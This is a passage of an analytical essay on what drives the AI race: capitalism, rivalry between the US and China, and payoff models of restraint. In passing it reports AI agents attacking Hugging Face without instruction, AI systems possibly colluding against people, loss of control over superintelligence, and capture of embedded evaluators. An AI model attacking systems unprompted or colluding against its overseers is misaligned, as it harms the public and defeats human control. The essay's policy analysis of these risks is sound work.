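Marxist writers on AI try to explain why the prize is so large. *Inhuman Power* (Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, 2019) takes its title from Marx, who wrote in 1844 of an "inhuman power" that ends up ruling over everything. The book presents AI as the culmination of that process, "the power of autonomous capital". Owners have always needed workers, but workers can quit, strike or ask for more money, so owners have replaced them with machines where they could. Earlier machines still needed people to do the thinking. According to *Inhuman Power*, as quoted in Khreiche's *Book Review* (2020), AI development aims at "unprecedented independence from labour".

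They expect AI to become part of the economy's infrastructure, as railways did in the nineteenth century, and call it the "means of cognition". If they are right, Marx's coercive laws of competition apply to AI's customers as well as its developers. An insurer or a software firm buys AI because its rivals are buying it, and those purchases fund further AI development. Replacing the head of one AI company would not reduce that demand.

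In 2019 the book listed OpenAI as Elon Musk's non-profit. Seven years later, OpenAI was preparing to go public at a valuation above a trillion dollars. This change fits the book's theory that the need for capital overrides an organisation's founding purpose. It also fits a theory about ambitious founders, and one case can't show which is right.

According to Khreiche, Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors think that a few oligopolists firmly control the industry because AI needs so much data. This raises a difficulty for their book's case that capitalism drives the race. A few large firms usually find it easier to restrain each other than hundreds of small ones do, so an oligopoly ought to be able to slow down if its members wish to. A defender can reply that the companies are still competing for a place in the oligopoly. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes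 Anthropic and OpenAI as competing to establish dominance before they list their shares, and firms in that position have little reason to be patient.

### Karpf on companies that police themselves

Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, makes a narrower argument that doesn't depend on a theory of capital. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he calls an unregulated race for market share and investors' money "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". He grants that Amodei believes his own warnings, but observes that Amodei is not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share listing.

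Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators. Banks do have supervisors on their premises, as Amodei says, but only because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he argues that an evaluator with the same skills who sits nearby and earns a fifth as much will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, the money will come from people with a large stake in the company. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that had approved its misleading accounts.

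Mandatory monitoring can fail too, as it did at Enron. American law required the company to have outside auditors, but Enron paid its auditor, Andersen, and also paid it for consulting. A law that only required AI companies to admit evaluators could fail in the same way. Someone other than the companies would have to appoint the evaluators and set their pay, as the court in Los Angeles appointed the watermaster.

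Karpf is less fair when he writes that Amodei wants the public to trust the industry to regulate itself, since Amodei has called for legislation. His stronger complaint is that Amodei favours rules that Anthropic already follows. Such rules might be good, but supporting them is not evidence that Anthropic would accept a rule that made it lose its lead.

### From liability to public ownership

Karpf would leave the companies in private hands but have the government enforce rules on them. He cites Lina Khan's argument that the Federal Trade Commission could already do much more to hold them accountable for the harm their products cause. Liability works poorly against the largest risks, though, because no company could pay for a catastrophe.

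Hendrycks also asks for regulation and cooperation between governments, because he thinks that armies face the same selection pressures as firms. He also proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems band together to restrain any that tries to seize power, though he admits that these systems might instead collude against people. Alexander hopes for a "Gardener", a power that would stand above all the competitors and cultivate human values. If that Gardener is itself an AI, developers have one more reason to build powerful AI before somebody worse does.

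The Marxists think measures like these do not remove the cause. Khreiche reports that *Inhuman Power* finds even a basic income combined with ecological planning insufficient, and sees more promise in movements for ecosocialism, shrinking economies and slower technology. According to its publisher's blurb, only communist revolution can prevent AI from making humanity obsolete or turning it into a species of wage-earning transhumans. A revolution would be very slow to address a danger that developers expect within a few years.

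Public ownership is a remedy between regulation and revolution. If the US government owned all the American AI companies, it could order them to slow down without worrying about shareholders. Owning only one would leave it competing with the others. But even a government that owned them all might not want to slow down, because the US is one of the two countries whose governments have set out to lead the world in AI.

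### Industries that capitalist countries have slowed down

An obvious objection to blaming capitalism is that capitalist countries often hold back profitable industries. An American company can't sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed years of trials. Airlines can't fly passengers in uncertified aircraft, and nobody can run a commercial reactor without a licence. These laws delay cautious and reckless firms equally. Financing in advance does not always require speed, either. Investors fund drug trials for years before any revenue arrives because rivals must also wait for approval and a patent protects the winner.

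Defenders of the structural view reply that these laws usually came after people had died. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the following year Congress required proof that drugs were safe before they could be sold. Two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956, killing 128 people, and Congress created a new federal aviation agency in 1958. Civilian nuclear power is a partial exception. American law required licences from 1954, before the country's first commercial reactors were running, although people already feared the technology because of Hiroshima.

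They also reply that competition weakens the rules. Homeland Security Newswire cites the Boeing 737 Max, whose limitations Boeing hid under pressure to catch up with Airbus. The American regulator had left much of the safety review to Boeing's employees. The law still had some force, because governments around the world grounded the aircraft after two crashes killed 346 people.

Marx's history of the English factory laws supports both sides. Parliament passed five labour laws between 1802 and 1833 but provided no money to enforce them. The Factory Act of 1833 limited children under 13 to eight hours a day and those under 18 to twelve. Mill owners responded by moving these young workers in and out of work throughout a fifteen-hour day, so that inspectors could not tell how long anyone had worked. Parliament passed a stricter law in 1844. By then workers were campaigning for a ten-hour day,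 and manufacturers needed their support to repeal tariffs on grain. Owners who had obeyed the law were also complaining to Parliament about competitors who broke it.

By the 1860s Marx could describe the regulated cotton mills as England's model industry. He wrote that capital is reckless of workers' health "unless under compulsion from society", and he thought society had supplied that compulsion in some places. The factory laws support this weak structural claim. Regulating the mills took more than forty years, which supports the strong claim.

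AI law would also have to cover more than most of these examples do. Drug regulators mainly protect the public from products on sale, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing. A reactor licence is a closer comparison because it covers what happens inside the plant.

### Racing without shareholders

Chinese developers race under a Communist Party that can overrule any shareholder. If capitalism alone drove the race, one might expect the party to have used that power to slow it. Those who blame capitalism can reply that Chinese firms also compete for customers, engineers and capital. Alibaba and Baidu are listed in both New York and Hong Kong. Since China has both a powerful state and fierce markets, we can't tell from its participation what would happen without the markets.

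The Soviet Union comes closer to a test of whether capitalism is the cause. It built the Chernobyl reactor without shareholders or market rivals, and its officials did not tell the operators about faults that the designers knew of, much as Boeing hid the limits of the 737 Max. This fits Alexander and Hendrycks's argument, which covers every kind of competition, including arms races. It is harder to reconcile with the view that public ownership would make AI safe, because institutions other than markets can also produce a race that erodes safety.

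### When restraint should give way

People who blame capitalism expect any restraint to be brief, cheap or popular with investors, and expect companies to drop it when their lead shrinks. The timing would be some evidence of the cause. If the cause is pressure from rivals, a company should abandon restraint as one of them catches up. If the cause is its spending commitments, it should do so before a large payment or a share sale, even if its rivals are far behind. Selection against restrained companies would be harder to notice, because a company could keep every promise and still matter less each year.

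In September, Martin reports, Altman said that safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share listing. This is some evidence that safety can outweigh commercial pressure, since putting off a listing can be costly, but the delay does not slow research. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI kept waiting after Anthropic had listed and raised its money.

The prediction needs a time limit, or its defenders could dismiss any example of costly restraint by saying it will end eventually. A year would be fair. If a leading company gave up a large part of its revenue for a year, let a rival overtake it and still kept its investors, that would be strong evidence against the view.

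## The case that rivalry between states drives the race

No authority above Washington and Beijing can make both slow down. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz called this lack of a common authority "anarchy", by which he did not mean chaos. A robbery victim can call the police, but a state under attack has only its own strength and allies who may not help, so each state has to provide for its own security.

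Waltz modelled this theory, known as structural realism, on economics. He thought anarchy pressures states to copy successful rivals for fear of falling behind, just as competition pressures firms to do so. Marx had made much the same claim about mill owners.

### From anarchy to competition

In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer argues that even a great power that wants only to survive will try to dominate. He assumes that no authority stands above states, that every great power has some ability to attack, that none can be certain of another's intentions, and that all of them want to survive and act rationally. He reasons that under these conditions a great power is safest when it is much stronger than everyone else. Gowan, in *A Calculus of Power*, compares the states in such theories to billiard balls, because the theorist can ignore what is inside them. Mearsheimer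 maintains his position in *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026), which surveys 226 years of competition between great powers. A summary by India's World, published under the same title, quotes him as saying that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

Waltz thought that states want enough power to be secure, and that those that reach for more provoke the others to unite against them. In an AI race, a state that behaves as he expects needs to keep up and might accept equal limits on both sides, whereas one that behaves as Mearsheimer expects wants to stay ahead and would dislike any agreement that let its rival draw level.

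### Jervis's security dilemma

Two states can end up in an arms race even if neither wants anything the other has. Jervis (1978) explains in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the things a state does for its own safety make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. A government that knows its own intentions are peaceful tends to assume that its rival knows this too, so it takes the rival's new weapons as proof of hostility and builds more of its own.

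How badly rivalry between states turns out depends partly on whether attack or defence has the advantage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defence has the advantage and a state can offset each dollar its rival adds in arms with 50 cents of its own. If A spends an extra $100, B responds with $50, A responds with $25, and the increases shrink until the total reaches about $200. If attack has the advantage and offsetting a dollar costs $1.20, B responds with $120, A responds with $144, and the increases keep growing. An advantage for attack also gives a state in a crisis a reason to strike first if it would lose by waiting.

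The other variable is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. A fortress protects its owner without threatening anyone far away, so a state that builds only fortresses reveals something about its intentions. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm as aggressors do | Some mutual alarm, but both sides can be fairly secure |
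| **Attack and defence look different** | Aggression is possible, but preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thinks most periods of history resemble the top right cell. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left one, partly because its leaders wrongly believed that whoever attacked first would win quickly. In fact, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. He writes that if the leaders had understood the weapons they already owned, they could have been in the bottom right cell.

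### One model for trade, defence and attack

AI belongs in the top row. A Spanish diplomat between the wars joked that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". AI is even harder to classify, because a model that finds flaws in software helps its owner repair them and helps an attacker exploit them, and the same model may be used mostly to write code for paying customers.

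Commercial use makes a state's intentions harder to judge. Jervis observes that a new railway alarms the neighbours more if it has no commercial value, since its builder can want it only for war. Almost any data centre has commercial value, so a rival has less reason to panic when a state builds one, but also gets less warning if that state is preparing an attack.

American limits on chip exports illustrate the dilemma. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), Amodei believes that restricting China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them could widen the American lead over the next three to five years. He wants the lead partly so that American companies can slow down without falling behind. Beijing sees the same policy as an attempt to keep China weak. *Назван исход гонки в ИИ по версии Трампа* (2026), from the Russian outlet MK.ru, reports that China responded by speeding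 up its own chip development, and that in 2025 it restricted exports of the rare-earth metals that chipmakers need.

It is harder to say whether AI favours attack or defence. In cybersecurity, a defender can fix a flaw once and send the repair to everyone, but an attacker needs to find only one flaw that somebody has left unfixed. Nuclear weapons still matter more to the survival of states. Jervis argues that they work like a very strong defence, because an attacker who expects devastating retaliation gains nothing by striking first. As long as that holds, the United States and China can each lag somewhat in AI without risking conquest. The case for racing almost regardless of the consequences depends on the belief that AI will end this protection.

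### The decisive advantage

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of that belief in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). He thought that AI could plausibly do the work of AI researchers by 2027. Vast numbers of copies might then make a decade of progress in a year or less, and go on to design new weapons. He compared the likely mismatch between the leading state and its rivals to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with far better technology routed Iraq's large army. Better sensors might even locate the submarines on which nuclear retaliation depends. He argued that a lead of months could therefore be decisive.

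Aschenbrenner also used safety as an argument for racing. He argued that a country with a two-year lead could spend some of that time making its systems safe, while a country with a two-month lead could not. This is a serious point, but it justifies building a lead only if the leader later uses the time to be cautious.

Aschenbrenner's argument is weak where it moves from inventing a weapon to having enough of them to disarm a nuclear power. Factories, tests and deployment take time, and a rival that saw the weapons coming might attack or sabotage the project first. Jervis quotes a similar claim by American advocates of the hydrogen bomb, who said that if the Russians got it first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Their opponents thought the United States was secure enough to survive coming second. Aschenbrenner could answer that AI, unlike the hydrogen bomb, may improve itself. His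 case therefore depends on AI research speeding up very sharply and on the results reaching the battlefield before anyone can respond.

Since that essay, a US official has voiced the same idea. National Herald's *Donald Trump touts AI lead, hits China and Europe on energy* reports that the energy secretary, Chris Wright, said the leading nation in AI would become the leading military power. Amodei also accepts part of the idea. Kumari reports that he thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and that any broader agreement must be either verifiable or too limited for cheating to bring an "existential military advantage" (her paraphrase).

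### Winning as American policy

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 had three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and power plants, and American leadership abroad. It told agencies to remove rules that hold back AI development, and to consider a state's AI regulations when deciding where federal money goes. In its opening pages, Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", which is closer to Mearsheimer's idea of security than to Waltz's. The plan also supported research on controlling AI systems and tests for national-security risks, so the administration evidently thought some safety work was worthwhile if it did not slow development.

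Trump has become blunter since. In a July 2026 interview, he said that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race" and that he wanted some guard rails but "as little as possible", according to Prokerala's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). When a reporter asked on 13 September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins", according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He wanted to keep America's lead over China, and blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". Later that month, he said that nobody could come second in the race because there would be only a winner and a loser, MK.ru reports.

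This leaves out the option of joint restraint, as a British army memorandum did in 1903. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, if Russia did, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither would. If the only outcomes considered are winning and losing, joint restraint can't appear in the comparison, however good it might be.

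Trump hasn't explained what winning the race would bring. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* quotes the China analyst Lizzi Lee, who says "AI isn't the moon landing" and thinks China could gain enormous influence by making capable AI cheap and ubiquitous, even if America leads at the frontier. But Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says in the same report that Beijing "very much sees it as a race". China's foreign ministry warns against "narratives of threat" and calls for cooperation, but a country trying to catch up would have good reason to say that.

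### Why governance may need a crisis

If neither power will hold back first, agreement may have to wait for a shock. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London institute Chatham House, consider coordinated rules unlikely until the political harm of doing nothing clearly outweighs the drawbacks of coordinating.

Their main reason is the deadlock between Washington and Beijing. According to Chatham House, the United States has no incentive to bind its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China cannot accept inspections that open its companies' model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to outsiders. Smaller powers want American or Chinese technology too much to insist on strict rules. The United Nations works by consensus and cannot enforce its decisions on large states. Regulators also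 lack the computers and staff to test frontier models themselves. Governments and their publics no longer agree on which evidence to trust, so they can't settle how dangerous the systems are.

The claim about American incentives overlooks what a treaty could offer. Regulating at home would do nothing about dangerous Chinese systems, whereas a treaty could secure Chinese restraint in return for American restraint. Washington might still reject that exchange, despite its value. China's objection to inspections is harder to overcome, since any limit on training needs some way to check compliance.

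Chatham House argues that a crisis could help because it shortens the time for decisions, weakens those who would veto them and makes coordination look like a solution. Precedents include the nuclear safety conventions that followed the Chernobyl disaster. Chatham House also concedes, in its chapter on crises, that not every crisis changes how governments govern.

The July attack on Hugging Face resembles one kind of crisis they have in mind, a failure that shows people have less control over AI than they assumed. An American-Chinese channel for reporting incidents came after it, but no binding limit on development did. The shock may have been too small, though the same could be said of any shock that fails to produce a treaty. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that a wake-up call will work, since policymakers are growing used to AI progress. A crisis could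 even speed up the race, because an AI system that breaks into well-defended networks also shows generals how they could use one.

### What realists disagree about

Jervis wrote his article to explain why rivals often cooperate. He lists much the same factors as Askell and colleagues did for companies, but puts the most weight on what a state loses if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. Inspection helps by giving warning of cheating. Dividing one large bargain into small ones also helps, because each side can check the last step before taking the next, and a single betrayal does little harm. Amodei's graded levels of agreement with China follow the same logic.

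Shared danger does not always help. If mutual racing would be worse for each side than pacing alone, the result may be the game of Chicken instead of an assurance game. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma table, pacing alone is worth 2 and mutual racing 1. A now does best to pace if it is sure that B will race, but to race if it thinks B will pace. Each side therefore gains by convincing the other that it will never stop. A president's vow to win might be partly such a tactic, which is dangerous if both governments use it.

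Other realists see more room for cooperation. In the mid-1990s Charles Glaser, who calls himself a contingent realist, argued that arms control can protect a state's security, since a state that starts an arms race may lose the race. Mearsheimer would reply that intentions can change faster than a state can rearm. Jervis takes that worry seriously, recalling that British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances because they thought Germany was merely insecure and did not want to provoke it.

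Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, calls the theory a major advance but objects that it neglects institutions and domestic politics. American politics in September supports this objection. AsiaOne reports that Hakeem Jeffries, the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for decisive action to slow AI development, while the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, wanted some safety measures but feared losing the edge over China. However, Jeffries did not have to answer for the consequences of slowing down, and a structural realist would expect him to sound more like Johnson if he did.

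### Do governments drive the companies?

Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. Either race might be driving the other. Governments that fear a foreign rival may push companies forward, or companies may play up the threat from that rival to escape regulation.

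The companies have a clear motive to play up the rivalry. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels rose by more than 50% in the four years to 2025, and that France and Germany successfully pressed for weaker rules on large AI models in the name of competitiveness. Jervis similarly warned that the influence of arms manufacturers can make a government want weapons for reasons other than safety. None of this shows that the rivalry is invented, because companies can exploit a real threat just as easily.

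Cases where security and profit conflict are more informative. Limits on chip exports to China cost American chipmakers sales in a huge market, so a government that imposes them is not simply doing what the industry wants. But in August 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China a less powerful chip in return for 15% of the revenue. That bargain is hard to explain by fear of China alone.

In another such case, in September 2026, Trump still opposed a slowdown after Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had joined the other company heads in supporting a more controlled pace, according to Anews' *Trump opposes slowing down AI development amid competition with China* (2026). If the rivalry had been only the companies' excuse, his resistance should have weakened when they stopped using it. This evidence is inconclusive, though, because Amodei, for one, still worried about China, and chipmakers and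 investors had not asked for a slowdown. The economy's dependence on AI spending would also give a president reason to protect the companies even without Chinese competition.

A better test would be whether the American government would accept a joint slowdown that China had agreed to, that inspectors could verify and that left the American lead intact. A government racing out of fear should be willing to accept, while one that mainly wants to protect growth and share prices should still refuse.

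### When the companies ask to slow down

If rivalry between states is the main cause of the race, we would expect governments to block a slowdown even when their own companies ask for one. Trump's response to Amodei fits this prediction. We would also expect Beijing to overrule any Chinese developer that wants to hold back. Elections should not change this, so even a Democratic president elected on a promise to slow AI down would find reasons not to, unless China was slowing down as well.

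Realists would disagree about how states would respond to a verifiable offer. In Mearsheimer's theory, they would reject any deal that might let a rival catch up, while in Jervis's they would accept one if they could survive its failure. The incident channel doesn't test these theories, because neither country weakens its position by reporting an accident. A shared cap on the size of training runs would require the leader to give up some of its advantage, so the US response to a credible Chinese offer of a cap would be much better evidence.

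## The views that reject the choice between the two

Both explanations assume that the competitors are in a race and would be better off out of it. Some critics dispute this, arguing that talk of a race helps create it, that racing would harm even the winner, or that AI companies are already moving at about the right speed.

### How talk of a race can start one

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) separates the dangers of an actual race from the dangers of describing AI development as one. A race tempts developers to cut corners on safety and makes conflict more likely. The description can do harm before a race begins, because people act on what they expect their rivals to do.

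The assurance game shows how this can happen. Suppose A thinks there is a 70% chance that B will pace. With the payoffs used earlier, pacing is worth 3.1 to A on average and racing 2.7, so A paces. Then lobbyists persuade A's government that B is probably racing, and A's estimate drops to 40%. Pacing is now worth 2.2 and racing 2.4, so A races. B sees this and races too. A's officials conclude that the lobbyists were right, although B would have kept pacing if A had. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors believe a false rumour and withdraw their money.

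Even if A's leaders are sure that B would rather pace, they should expect B to race in self-defence if they think A's own politicians have convinced B that A will race. So a speech meant for voters at home can start a race if foreign officials believe it.

The United States has misjudged a rival in this way before. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. Satellite photographs soon showed that the United States was ahead, but it still built about a thousand new long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union spent years catching up.

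In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh examined whether China was racing to build AGI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI* that he found no support for the idea in China's public rhetoric, or in public evidence about how much it invested and how far it had concentrated its resources. They add that governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, that researchers still moved between leading labs and countries, and that developers released many frontier models for anyone to download. A government would be unlikely to give away its best models if it expected AGI to decide who dominates the world.

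This evidence dates from 2025 and covers only what was public. Those who think China is racing can point to Alibaba. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plans are not a government's, but the American race also began with companies. Giving models away can also be a national strategy because, as the Stimson Center notes, open models help China shape technical standards and rely less on American technology.

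China may therefore be competing hard in AI without racing for AGI. The difference matters because ordinary competition has no finish line, so a country that comes second can still catch up and has less reason to give up safety for speed. The Stimson Center points out that the space race had clear milestones, such as the Moon landing, but researchers can't agree on what would count as AGI.

American technology companies have spread the story of a race with China through newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. OpenAI has used it to argue against rules on copyrighted material. *Against the new space race* lists pressure on governments to regulate less as one of the main problems with such rhetoric. The rhetoric can also change the payoffs, since a president who has promised voters victory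 will suffer politically for slowing down, even if China slows down as well.

The best reply is that talk of a race is mostly a symptom of competition. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh accept that it partly reflects real changes, such as companies competing for a limited pool of researchers and China announcing that it aims to lead the world in AI. And if the competitors face the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, they will race regardless of how anyone describes the situation.

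It is hard to tell how much the rhetoric matters. If China started racing for AGI, Ó hÉigeartaigh could blame American rhetoric, and his critics could say that China would have raced anyway. The timing might help distinguish the two explanations, since Chinese spending should jump after American declarations if rhetoric is the main cause and after American breakthroughs if competition is. Contributors to a Cambridge University collection of essays think the accuracy of the race framing matters less than its potential to become self-fulfilling, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. But accuracy matters a great deal in an assurance game, because good evidence that a rival is holding back is the best way to correct a false rumour that it is racing.

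### Why the winner might regret winning

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether the usual model of an arms race fits AI. Unlike the winner of an ordinary arms race, the winner of a race to build unsafe AI may die along with everyone else rather than enjoy the victory. She does not think it backward to refuse such a technology, and in a line quoted in *What if we just didn’t build AGI?*, she compares it to refusing radioactive toothpaste.

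In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) turn this into a systematic argument against a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. They grant advocates of such a project two premises. The first, which Aschenbrenner defended, is that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that states are rational, understand what ASI would do and care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that if both premises are true, a state that races must get past three dangers in turn.

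The first danger is war. If China's leaders believed that an American project would soon leave them defenceless, they would have a reason to attack its data centres before it was finished. The United States could avoid this risk only if China did not understand the stakes, could not see how far the project had got, or expected to win the race. But if China did not understand the stakes, it would not be racing. Secrecy would be unlikely to last, since Soviet spies got inside even the Manhattan Project. And if China expected to win, the race would be so close that neither side had time for safety work. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

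The second danger is losing control of the system. A machine that could defeat every army could also defeat the army of the state that built it. Losing control is more likely if the first premise is true. A decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could keep up with gradual improvement, and a sudden leap gives engineers the least time to work out how to control the system.

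The third danger is that the project succeeds and leads to a coup in the United States. The few people in charge of an obedient ASI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over China. That would make it much easier for them to seize power, and the country could lose the democracy that the race was meant to protect.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. In their illustrative numbers, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. In the earlier table, the threshold was one in two. This is why Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be good enough even if they are far from perfect. But the conclusion depends heavily on the 10,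 and the three dangers show only that mutual restraint is better than racing, not that it is five times better than winning alone.

They also give an example in which a rational state would still race. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds ASI. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control, so it builds. The example leaves out the danger of war. If racing also brought a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of racing would be 23.5%, more than the 20% risk of holding back, and the United States should hold back. But if it thought China was 50% likely to go ahead, it should race again. The argument therefore depends on how likely the rival is to stop if the United States does.

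Someone who believes in the race could also deny one of the premises. A follower of Mearsheimer would say that great powers want to dominate and would rather win alone. An optimist about controlling AI would call the second danger small. The most effective reply may be to deny that ASI would give a decisive advantage and keep racing anyway. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that most American politicians wanted a general technological lead over China rather than a dash for ASI, and that their argument doesn't rule out pursuing such a lead.

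This reply has become harder to defend since they wrote it, because they expected an ASI project to look different from civilian AI and to be separate from the economy. By 2026, Anthropic was using Claude, which it sells to the public, to write most of the company's code. A country that wants only a general lead might therefore enter the race for ASI without deciding to.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum divide the case for racing into four premises: AGI is feasible soon; controlling it would let a state dominate the others; a nation's security depends on who controls it; and some rival is racing or probably will. They first grant all four and argue that racing is still more dangerous than its supporters admit. Even an AI that does exactly what its owners intend could help a small group seize power, provoke a preventive war, or gradually take over so much work that people lose control of their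 institutions. Better engineering alone can't prevent these outcomes, and laws and treaties take time, which AI doesn't shorten much.

Racing also makes safety research less useful. A test showing that a model is dangerous helps only if the model's developer can then stop. And if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

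Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then question the second premise. A state with slightly better AI than a rival may not be able to dominate it, and staying far ahead is difficult because the rival can steal the leader's model, train its own on that model's answers, or sabotage the leader's data centres. Very fast progress might widen the lead, but it would also make it more likely that no human controls the resulting AI.

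They illustrate the argument with a payoff table that starts as a prisoner's dilemma. The dangers reduce the value of mutual racing from 2 to 1, and the doubts about domination reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as mutual restraint. They say that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But in this table, a state that races does as well as one that holds back if its rival holds back, and better if its rival races (1 instead of 0), so a cautious player would still race.

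Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends on their claim that holding back makes a rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival holds back 60% of the time if you do but only 20% of the time if you race. Restraint is then worth 1.8 and racing 1.4. If your restraint raises the figure only from 20% to 40%, restraint is worth 1.2 and racing is still worth 1.4. So the fourth premise is the one to dispute. Someone who believes in the race will say that the rival will race regardless, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what to do if that were certain. They think it never is, and would use negotiation, and perhaps threats of sabotage, to make it less likely.

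In Roussel and colleagues' model of two rival states, the outcome depends heavily on how bad leaders think a catastrophe would be. A state that races accepts a 15% risk of one. If leaders think it would be much worse than losing to a rival, both states pause. If they think it less serious and the two states are nearly level, racing is the only stable outcome. Roussel and colleagues hope that leaders will come to fear a catastrophe more, and they cite expert statements and a poll in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But experts and voters don't make the decision, and Trump's remarks in September suggest that he doesn't share their fear.

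### Whether there is anything to cure

*What if we just…didn't build AGI?* (Sharpe, 2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, described the race as a coordination problem. Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, replied in a comment that it isn't a tragedy of the commons. A factory that dumps its waste in a river can leave the harm to people downstream, but if AI caused human extinction, the company's own founders, staff and investors would die too. The main benefits, such as higher incomes and earlier medical breakthroughs, would also go to almost everyone. In his view, each company therefore already has good reason to weigh the risks and benefits much as society would.

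On this view, the companies appear to be racing only because they disagree about the facts. Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society develops AI until the next gain in living standards is no longer worth the added risk of extinction. Someone who expects large gains and little risk will want to go faster than someone who expects the opposite, and an agreement to slow down would not settle which of them is right.

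Jones's model has a single planner and no competitors, so it can't show that competitors would choose the planner's pace. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going faster adds 0.1 percentage points to everyone's risk of death, and that each person would pay $10,000 to avoid this. If the benefits of going faster are worth $6,000 to each person, everyone is $4,000 worse off, including the founder of the fastest company. But if beating a rival also brings that founder $100 million, he comes out far ahead. Facing the same danger as everyone else therefore doesn't align his interests with theirs unless he also shares the prize.

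Barnett's view can still hold despite this objection if the extra prize is small, or if other pressures slow AI down too much. For instance, politicians can win votes by restricting a technology, while everyone shares the loss of its benefits. So private interests could in principle produce a pace that is too slow, too fast or about right.

If the companies would prefer that everyone slowed down, we should expect them to lobby for industry-wide limits while going as fast as they can themselves. There was little sign of this when Barnett wrote in May 2025. By September 2026, Amodei was proposing limits for every frontier company, and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. This counts against the idea that the companies were content with the speed they had chosen, unless they had come to think AI more dangerous or had some other reason to want limits.

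The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen is more confident that speed is good. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), he argues that AI has no goals of its own and won't decide to kill anyone, and that it could improve almost everything people care about. If so, delaying it would lead to deaths that better medicine could have prevented. He thinks the greatest risk is that China will dominate AI instead of the West. But his reassurance about goals looks weaker after the attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out without anyone telling them to, whether or not they wanted anything in the human sense.

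### When a slowdown is good for business

The companies are losing money, and The American Conservative suspects that they also want a slowdown so that they can spend less. OpenAI's revenue reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, but its costs grew faster. If every company agreed to slow down, each could spend less on training without fearing that a rival would overtake it. An agreement with China would also restrain the makers of cheap open models such as DeepSeek and Kimi K3, which compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's products. Altman said he delayed OpenAI's share listing for safety reasons, but the losses may have mattered as much.

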